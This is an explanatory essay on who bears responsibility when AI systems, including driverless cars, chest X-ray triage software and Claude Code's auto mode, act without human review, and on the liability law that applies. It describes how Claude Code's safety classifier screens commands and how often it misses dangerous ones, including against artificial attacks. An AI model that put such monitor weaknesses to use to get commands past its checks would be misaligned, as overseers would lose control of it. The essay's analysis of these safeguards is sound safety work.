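# Who is responsible when an AI acts alone because it judged the situation safe

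## How an AI decides when to act without a human

Some AI systems judge which cases are safe enough to handle alone and which need a human. A driverless taxi covers most of a journey alone but sends a question to a remote worker when the road ahead is unclear. Software for reading chest X-rays can report a scan as normal without a radiologist and leave the doubtful scans to one. A coding assistant runs most commands without asking but holds back those that could do damage. Sometimes a system wrongly judges a case safe and causes harm that no human had a chance to prevent by reviewing the case. It is not obvious whether responsibility for that harm lies with the person nearest to the system, the company that designed it, the organisation that put it to work, or no one in particular.

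Letting an AI act without a human approving each step is becoming common. Anthropic added an "auto mode" to its coding assistant, Claude Code, on 24 March 2026 (Simon Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of each command. By August, Anthropic was making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, it announced the same default for most Claude apps.

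### From a case to an action

When an AI system receives a case, such as an X-ray, a blocked lane or a command that would delete files, it estimates how likely the case is to end in harm. If the estimated risk is below a level called the escalation threshold, the system acts alone. Above the threshold, it must escalate the case to a human reviewer, who may be a driver, doctor, programmer or remote worker. The system's safety judgement is its classification of a case as safe enough to handle alone.

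*GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a model for automated decisions, states the rule in terms of confidence instead of risk. The system gives the model's answer when the model's confidence in it, p, is at least a threshold τ, and defers when p is below τ. Two quantities describe the system's performance: coverage, the share of all cases it handles alone, and selective risk, the share of those cases it gets wrong. Raising τ lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too. *READY or Not* (2026), on the use of AI agents in companies, traces the optimal form of the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970.

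A rule that lets an AI act alone when its estimate of the risk is no higher than a set threshold depends on the system's calibration, which is how closely its estimates match how often harm occurs. If the system estimates a 1% risk in each of 1,000 cases, about ten should end in harm. If forty do, a 1% threshold allows four times the risk its author intended.

The simplest way to estimate risk is with a fixed list of permitted actions. Aurora (2026) and other self-driving companies described their practice in letters to US senator Edward Markey. May Mobility's practice comes close to a list, since its remote workers suggest or approve any driving choice that may take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Anyone can read a list in advance, but the people who write it cannot foresee every context. In its configuration guide for Claude Code, Anthropic warns that a narrow rule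 permitting one familiar command can still let a destructive variant of that command through unchecked.

Medicine more often uses a numerical risk score. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) ran 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals through a commercial product that scores ten kinds of abnormality from 0 to 100. They counted an X-ray as normal if 100 minus its highest score exceeded a threshold. A threshold on a score can be moved by changing one number.

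A model's own reasoning can also determine when an AI acts without a human, as in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing those inside the project folder are on a fixed list of actions that need no further check. Everything else, including most commands that reach outside the project, goes to a second AI model, the classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and reviews the action again with written reasoning only if it flagged it. It sees the user's messages and the proposed commands but none of the assistant's explanations, so the assistant cannot persuade it to allow a bad command. If the classifier blocks an action, the assistant looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system turns to the human, or shuts down if no human is present. The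 wording of the classifier's rules sets the threshold for acting alone, rather than a single number.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A safety judgement can miss a danger (a false negative) or raise a false alarm by escalating or blocking something harmless (a false positive). Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Anthropic found that, at launch, the quick filter in Claude Code let through 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised missed dangers to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 real incidents, so one more or one fewer miss changes it by about two percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic's staff examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous command but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it treated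 a vague instruction such as "clean up the PR" (a batch of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic reported that later revisions cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks devised by the safety firm Apollo Research, though those attacks differ too much from the 52 incidents for a direct comparison.

In an invented example, a hospital puts 10,000 chest scans through an AI system, and 600 of them show serious disease. At a strict threshold, the system reports 3,000 scans as normal without a radiologist's review, but six of these show serious disease. Those six are 1% of the diseased patients and 0.2% of the scans reported as normal. The remaining 7,000 scans go to radiologists, and 6,406 of them are false alarms.

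Suppose the hospital then loosens the threshold, and the system clears 5,000 scans and misses 30 cases of disease, an average of 0.6%. The original 3,000 scans account for six of those misses, so the 2,000 added scans contain the other 24, a risk of 1.2%. Whoever decides whether to loosen the threshold needs this marginal risk rather than the average, because the decision affects only the added scans. In return, radiologists have 1,976 fewer healthy scans to read, about 82 for each additional miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is. Once someone has expressed that in numbers, a formula can be used to set the threshold.

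Real data show the same pattern. In the Dutch study, a strict threshold cleared 314 X-rays, four of them with urgent findings, and a looser one cleared 753, 28 of them with urgent findings. The additional 439 scans therefore included 24 with urgent findings. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarises a study in which a Danish team led by the radiologist Louis Plesner tested several thresholds on 1,961 patients. Figures for that study from HCPLive, a medical news site, allow the marginal risk to be calculated for each step from a stricter threshold to a looser one. In the table, sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that the system catches.

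| Loosening of the threshold | Average risk before | Average risk after | Risk among the added scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hospital | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Dutch hospitals, strict to default | 1.3% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| Danish hospitals, 99.9% to 99% sensitivity | 0.6% | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| Danish hospitals, 99% to 98% sensitivity | 3.4% | 5.9% | 23% |

In the last step the system cleared about 53 more scans, and 12 of them were abnormal. The Danish and Dutch rows are not comparable, because the Danish count includes minor abnormalities and the Dutch count includes only urgent ones. The misses also differ in severity. One of the four at the strict Dutch threshold was a mass that a CT scan confirmed, while another was a lymph node that earlier scans had shown to be stable. Plesner found that the AI's mistakes were on average more severe for the patient than radiologists' mistakes, probably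 because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation.

The choice of denominator can make a system look safer. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a system at five British hospital sites for a year without letting it affect care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and the researchers found 31 clinically significant misses. They give the miss rate as 0.05% of all the X-rays, but it is 0.25% of those the system would have cleared.

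### Four choices behind an unreviewed act

Before an AI system acts alone, someone has designed how it judges safety, set the threshold for acting without a human, chosen where to use it and arranged for people to review the cases it escalates. One company may do all of this, as Waymo largely does with its driverless taxis. Often the work is split between a maker, which designs the system, and a deployer, such as a hospital, employer or taxi operator, which uses it.

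The maker is not always the only one who builds the system. In the Dutch study, researchers took a product made for finding abnormalities and turned it into a tool for clearing normal scans. The looser of their two thresholds, at which the tool missed 28 urgent findings, was the maker's recommended setting, but the maker had chosen it for a different task. If a hospital repurposed a product this way and a patient was harmed, the maker and the hospital could each blame the other's decision.

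Three parties can set the threshold at which Claude Code acts without a human. Anthropic ships default rules, an organisation can add its own, and an individual developer can add personal exceptions. A developer's exception can cancel one of the organisation's softer blocks. To set a limit that nobody can override, the organisation has to use a separate, stricter setting. It can also require a human check for particular commands.

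The choice of where to use the system also changes the risk, even if the threshold stays the same. If the invented hospital moved its system to a ward where serious disease was twice as common, and the system still missed 1% of diseased patients, it would miss 12 people in every 10,000 instead of six. Users also choose where to let an AI act alone. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who lets Claude Code act alone on his own code but reviews each step when the work affects other teams. People can disagree about these decisions. After Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, the school district asked the company to suspend service during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* by the safety researcher Philip Koopman.

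Human review also depends on staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They respond only when a car sends a request, and the car can reject their advice. Outsiders can't easily judge whether 70 is enough, because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. That report also found no federal standards for this work.

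Escalating a case to a human does not guarantee a good decision. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The system had escalated the right case and the reviewer made the error, although the car's software also failed to reject the wrong answer. *READY or Not* treats the escalation rate as insufficient evidence that a deployment is acceptable because the rate does not measure what happens after a human receives a case.

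### What "responsible" can mean

Responsibility covers several things that can fall on different parties. Suppose that one of the six missed patients in the invented hospital starts treatment months late. The system's clearance of the scan helped cause the delay, but that does not mean anyone is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of blame share: a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences; and freedom to act otherwise. A radiologist who never saw the scan, and had no say in how the hospital used the system, hardly meets the first two. The hospital's medical director may still have to answer for the harm by explaining to the patient what happened and what will change. An insurer that did nothing wrong may be the one that pays.

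Blame is hard to place when many people each contributed a little. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and their standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the engineers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person. One operator had grown used to ignoring the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and this helped a real danger go unnoticed.

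In law, negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, meaning the care a prudent person would have taken in the same position. The injured person usually has to prove both the failure and that it caused the harm, and liability depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable.

Under strict liability, a party can owe compensation even if it behaved reasonably. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that strict liability usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities and helps injured people who would struggle to prove fault.

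Product liability makes a manufacturer, and sometimes a seller, liable for harm that a defective product causes. This liability is often strict, meaning that it doesn't require proof of carelessness, but deciding whether a design was defective can come close to deciding whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as when an employer pays for an injury an employee causes in the course of the job. It normally applies only when the law treats the wrongdoer as a person, and the law does not treat an AI system as one.

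How these rules apply to a safety judgement is unsettled. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, a radiologist, Dr Hong, lists the lack of a legal framework for findings that AI misses as one problem with letting it read X-rays alone. Some people would hold the nearest human responsible, because the driver, doctor or programmer was there to supervise the system and could have stepped in. Others would hold the maker responsible, because it built the safety judgement that failed and knows most about its limits. There is also a case for holding the deployer responsible, because it chose to use the system in that setting, decided how many reviewers to employ and benefits from the work. Some philosophers hold that no one in particular may be fully to blame, because there can be harms for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame, known as a responsibility gap.

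## The view that the human in charge is responsible

The simplest answer is that the reviewer is responsible because they accepted the job of supervising the system, often for pay. A reviewer who distrusts the system can decline to use it or switch it off. In many accidents the reviewer is also the last person who could have prevented the harm, since the engineers who wrote the software finished months earlier and are not present.

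Another argument for this view concerns incentives. Watching a machine that rarely fails is dull, and people have less reason to keep doing it if they will never have to answer for a missed danger. On this argument, moving all responsibility to companies would remove one of the pressures that keep reviewers alert.

Some people can decline to use or supervise a system much more freely than others. A car owner can leave a driver-assistance feature off without penalty. An employee who refuses to supervise a system may lose their job, and a radiologist may have no say in which software the hospital buys.

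Traffic law for driver assistance rests on the same reasoning. These systems steer and adjust the car's speed but need a person to watch the road constantly, so the person at the wheel still has a driver's duties. Arizona, for example, requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians and forbids them to watch television while driving. According to *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson 2024), carmakers go further and argue that the driver is fully responsible when the system fails, because it requires constant human oversight. Robertson thinks this is probably wrong, partly because the carmakers' own marketing encouraged drivers to trust the systems. Prosecutors have nonetheless pursued drivers. In 2022 they charged a Tesla driver in California with vehicular manslaughter after the car, running on Autopilot, went through a red light and killed two people.

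Doctors owe their patients the care that a reasonably competent doctor would take, and they still owe it when they use software. A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI system's help and signs the report has adopted its conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, a court will normally ask what a competent radiologist would have seen. This reasoning works well when a radiologist reads the scan, but much less well when the software reports a scan as normal by itself, because no doctor has judged that scan.

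### Elish's objection

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, objects that the nearest human often takes the blame without having had control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to a human "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system". The misplaced blame protects the technology at the operator's expense.

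Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that cooled the system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

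Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a "minor incident". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that this account drew attention away from other people, including the designers of the control room and the managers who had left the pipe unrepaired for weeks.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to push the nose down. But by then the nose was so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action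 set off the alarm. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish concludes that responsibility has stayed with people even though control has moved to machines. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and its wording has not changed for decades, although software now does most of the flying. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

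Two famous accidents cannot show how common moral crumple zones are, and Elish studies American public perception, not legal liability. In her counterexample, the Therac-25 overdoses, blame fell on the manufacturer of the radiation machine because the technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned. Investigators had also worked for months before the public heard of the accidents, and Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soonest after an accident that attracts immediate publicity.

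### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, where her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

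| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", vehicle and bicycle, and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Registers an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
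| 1.2 | Registers a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and starts a one-second braking delay | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control as she steers | Begins to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new, stationary object. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its drivers had encountered such pedestrians. For more than four seconds after first detecting her, the car in effect judged the situation safe.

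Uber added the one-second delay because it feared that the software would brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist. During the delay, the car suppressed braking while the software checked the hazard or the driver took over. The car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the hardest braking that Uber permitted could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the software would not brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

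Uber had also set Volvo's factory emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain supports its results. In that test, a standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

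The evidence against Vasquez is strong as well. Uber's training had covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and its rules banned phone use at the wheel. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers, however, said that she was looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another, on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Either way, she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

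The agency named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. It found 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in the footage it reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018.

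Prosecutors charged only the driver. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, while the prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Because she pleaded guilty, no jury compared her conduct with the company's.

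### Blame for one's own inattention

The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's account. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Investigators later found that many of Uber's decisions had made a crash more likely.

Vasquez was still to blame for her inattention. She had little control over the software, but she could choose whether to play a television show. Uber's failures do not excuse hers, because one party's blame does not reduce another's. A driver can be fully to blame for not watching the road even if the company is also fully to blame for relying on one unsupervised person to watch it. Compensation is different, since the loss is fixed and each party's share reduces what the others owe.

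This reply to Elish covers only harm that attention would have prevented. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 were trying desperately to understand what was happening, but they lacked usable information. The reply also doesn't help much with a driver whose mind wanders. According to the NTSB, research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they watch a system less carefully the more reliable it is. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Lapses of attention were foreseeable, and Uber could have guarded against them. This is a better excuse for a driver whose mind wanders than for one who starts a television show.

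The crash also weakens the argument from incentives. Uber's drivers already faced dismissal for using a phone, but the company caught 18 of them using one anyway. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Neither measure relies on the driver's fear of blame. Legal responsibility may still make some reviewers more careful, but reviewers often fail even when they are trying, and blame can't prevent failures caused by a lack of ability.

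### How people divide blame

Experiments have tested whether the public tends to blame the human, as Elish suggests. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had one driver in control and another to monitor, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal role from 0 to 100. When only one driver made a mistake, that driver received more blame, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, the human's ratings were about 17 points higher than the machine's in each of the first two studies, which had 786 and 382 participants.

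A human's presence also lowered the machine's share. In the first study, a machine in control of the car scored 57 when a human monitored it and 68 when another machine did, although it behaved identically in both cases. The size of the effect is less certain. The gap between human and machine fell to 11 points when participants read realistic news articles, and to under 3 points when Awad and colleagues repeated that version with a representative sample of 2,000 people in the US.

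*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) examines crashes in which the automation fails and the driver must take over immediately. Participants blamed the driver most, even though drivers are known to have difficulty taking over that fast. These crashes are closer to what Elish describes than the Tempe crash is, because the driver need not have been careless.

Other findings seem to conflict with this. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents, even though they generally blame artificial agents less than humans. This may depend on what is being compared, since a self-driving car with no supervisor has no driver to blame, whereas a supervised car has one. In the second study by Awad and colleagues, a machine driving alone scored 76, compared with 60 for a machine with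 a human monitor. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites earlier research in which participants held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control.

The tendency to blame the human extends beyond driving. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a two-member bank lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, with no indication of which member had caused it. They assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was another human. The effect held even when participants imagined themselves as the human in the team. The researchers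 attribute it to participants' belief that the AI had less autonomy. They did not preregister the experiments by publicly fixing their methods and predictions in advance.

Legal rules can also push blame towards people, because an AI system cannot be a defendant. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the deployer. Blame that had gone to the AI often moved to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. The share of relevant responses in which this happened ranged from 27% to 73%, depending on how the researchers measured it, so the size of the shift is very uncertain.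 The users in these cases had put the AI to use, which makes them more like a programmer directing a coding assistant than a safety driver.

Stewart and Gallegos (2025) report that some court verdicts have gone to Tesla and others to the people injured when its Autopilot failed. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury divided the fault between the driver and the company. Experiments on blame can show that juries may lean towards blaming the nearest human, but not whether that human deserves the blame, which depends on what the person could have known and done.

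### Whether the system asked

A reviewer who received a case from the system is in a very different position from one who never saw it. The remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus's signals were off was answering a direct question. If the worker had a clear view of the bus and enough time to look, we can identify a mistake and reasonably ask whether the worker was careless. A radiologist has made no such mistake if the software cleared a scan without showing it to them.

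A person can fairly be held responsible for responding to a system's request for help only if they have the time, information and authority to act on it. The autopilot of Flight 447 handed control to the pilots, but the warnings that followed misled them. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

When an AI system misses a danger, it does not alert the human reviewer. The reviewer is then responsible only if they had a duty to watch without being alerted or made an earlier decision that led to the harm. Vasquez had a duty to watch, since Uber employed her to notice what the software missed. A programmer who uses Claude Code's auto mode has no duty to read every command, but may have chosen to turn the mode on or written the exception that let a harmful command through. The case for blaming the programmer is weaker if auto mode was on by default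 and nobody had explained its limits.

It is not clear how much weight the public gives to whether the system asked before acting. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) compares three ways of dividing a legal decision between a human and an AI system. The three differed in what the AI did, the human's authority and the chances to intervene, so the results cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

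A company could make reviewers responsible for every missed danger by requiring them to check everything the system does, but it would then lose most of the benefit of letting the system act alone. In the hypothetical hospital, radiologists would have to check the 3,000 scans that the software cleared, so they would again be reading all 10,000.

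## The view that the maker is responsible

Another view is that the company that designed the safety judgement is responsible. The company chose what the system measures, which data it learned from and usually the default threshold for treating a case as safe. When the system clears a dangerous case and no human sees it, the company's design has determined the outcome. On this view, a missed danger is a product failure, like a smoke alarm that doesn't go off in a fire.

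The maker is also best placed to notice errors. In the invented hospital, software that clears 3,000 scans is expected to miss about six patients with serious disease. If it misses ten, the hospital cannot tell whether the software has got worse, because chance alone would produce ten or more misses about one time in twelve. A maker that pools results from 100 such hospitals would expect 600 misses, and 1,000 would leave no doubt that the software had got worse. This advantage depends on hospitals reporting their misses, some of which come to light only months later.

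Once the maker finds an error, it can fix the problem for every user. A programmer who loses a folder to Claude Code learns to protect their own work, but a change to the classifier protects everyone's. The maker can also add the expected cost of injuries to its price, so that all its customers share a loss that would otherwise fall on one patient or pedestrian. And a company that has to pay for missed dangers can respond by changing the design, which a tired reviewer cannot do.

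The argument for holding the maker responsible is weaker when the harm depends on other people's decisions, such as which hospital ward uses the AI or how many radiologists are on duty.

### When a missed danger is a design defect

US product liability law varies by state, but courts mostly use two tests for a defective design. One comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute in 1998, which many courts follow. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and not using it made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person usually has to propose the alternative.

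Under the older consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that an injured person can rely on this test or can show that the design caused the injury, in which case the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court later confined the expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. That excludes most safety judgements by AI, since few patients know how often software should miss a faint shadow on an X-ray.

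A maker can also be liable for failing to warn. A useful warning about an AI's safety judgement would give the miss rate at each threshold and the conditions in which the maker measured it. Because Anthropic published its classifier's 17% miss rate, a user would find it harder to argue that nobody had warned them. But a warning does not excuse a design that the maker could reasonably have made safer, and it does not help a pedestrian, who never sees it.

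An injured person could propose a stricter escalation threshold as the alternative design. This is certainly feasible, because the maker may only have to change one number. But a stricter threshold is always possible, so if proposing one were enough to prove a defect, every system that acts alone would be defective, and the only safe design would be one that escalates everything. The injured person therefore has to show that the dangers caught by the stricter threshold would justify the extra false alarms, a comparison close to the Hand formula for negligence.

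Claude Code shows how hard that can be. At launch, the slower second stage of its command check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised missed dangers from 6.6% to 17%. A user harmed by a command that this stage let through could point to the quick first-stage filter alone as a safer design that already existed. But if one command in 10,000 is dangerous, then in a million commands the filter alone would catch about ten more dangerous ones and block about 81,000 more harmless ones. That is nearly 8,000 extra false alarms for each extra danger caught. Few juries would call that design reasonable, especially as people who face constant warnings stop reading them.

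A narrower rule, requiring the system to ask a human only before deleting something it could not restore, is easier to defend. It would raise far fewer false alarms and still prevent much of the worst harm. The injured person would also have to show that the human would have made the right decision. Asking a human does not guarantee this. For example, a remote worker in Austin gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

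### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal when oncoming traffic blocked her path. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

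Cruise's software was meant to judge after every collision whether it was safer to stay still or pull over out of traffic. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company told the federal road-safety regulator that the software had mistaken the impact for one from the side and so wrongly chose to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the timing from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already dragging the pedestrian. One of its cameras had her lower legs in view throughout.

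Koopman argues that, after hitting something its system classified as a possible pedestrian, the car should have needed a remote worker's permission to move. This rule is much better than a lower threshold for the whole journey. Cars rarely hit anything, so it would seldom delay one, and Cruise already had the staff and the video link. The rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane, but a short traffic jam is much less serious than the risk of driving over someone. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise for earlier blockages may have influenced the car's design.

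Cruise produced a second alternative, a software update written after the crash, and reported that the update would have kept the car where it was. In US federal courts, an injured person cannot use a later fix to prove that the original design was defective, but can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the maker denies this.

A designer only needed to foresee that a person might be under or near a car that had just hit something, not that a hit-and-run driver would throw a woman across a lane. This answers a defense Cruise could have raised, that the event was too strange to foresee. Its staff called the sequence an "insane hypothetical", and the company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this flaw would recur only once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The consumer-expectations test also applies, because ordinary people know what a driver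 should do after hitting someone.

The first impact is harder to judge. Exponent, the engineering firm that examined the crash, concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024). Koopman points out that the car had sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. By the investigation's figures, the car could still have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. A jury might blame the Nissan driver alone for the first impact and still find that Cruise's design caused the dragging.

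The crash also complicates the claim that makers will use what they know to prevent harm. According to Koopman, more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew of the dragging by the time the company briefed regulators and journalists. Yet Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator omitted the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Injured people need a way to obtain evidence that only the maker holds.

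### Whether software is a product in US law

Design-defect law helps an injured person only if what failed was a product. A car is plainly a product, and its software is part of it. But strict product liability usually applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and Cruise never sold its cars, which were all owned by Cruise or General Motors. A court could therefore treat an injured pedestrian's claim as a negligence claim against a taxi operator.

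It is more doubtful that software used over the internet counts as a product. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal. Someone harmed by a service generally has to prove negligence.

That view is starting to change, mainly through cases about chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that in May 2025 Judge Conway, in a federal court in Florida, treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions" within it. The ruling only let the claims proceed, and the case settled before the court reached their merits. Mondaq's *How Generative AI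 Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes a trend, which began with social media cases, towards looking at what software does and how it is designed.

OpenAI is fighting that trend. California has grouped many of the lawsuits over its chatbot ChatGPT into one proceeding in San Francisco, where the company has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. In October 2026, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

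Judge Conway's distinction should help people harmed by an agent's safety judgement. When an agent wrongly classifies a command as safe and deletes a folder, the complaint is about what the software did, not an idea or opinion. State officials have begun to raise such conduct in lawsuits. In the same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mostly over claims that its products were safe, and Iowa's suit includes a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

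Congress could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two senators introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims against both developers and deployers of AI systems (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). Makers of products that a federal agency has approved can argue that federal law blocks state claims.

### The European Union's new rules

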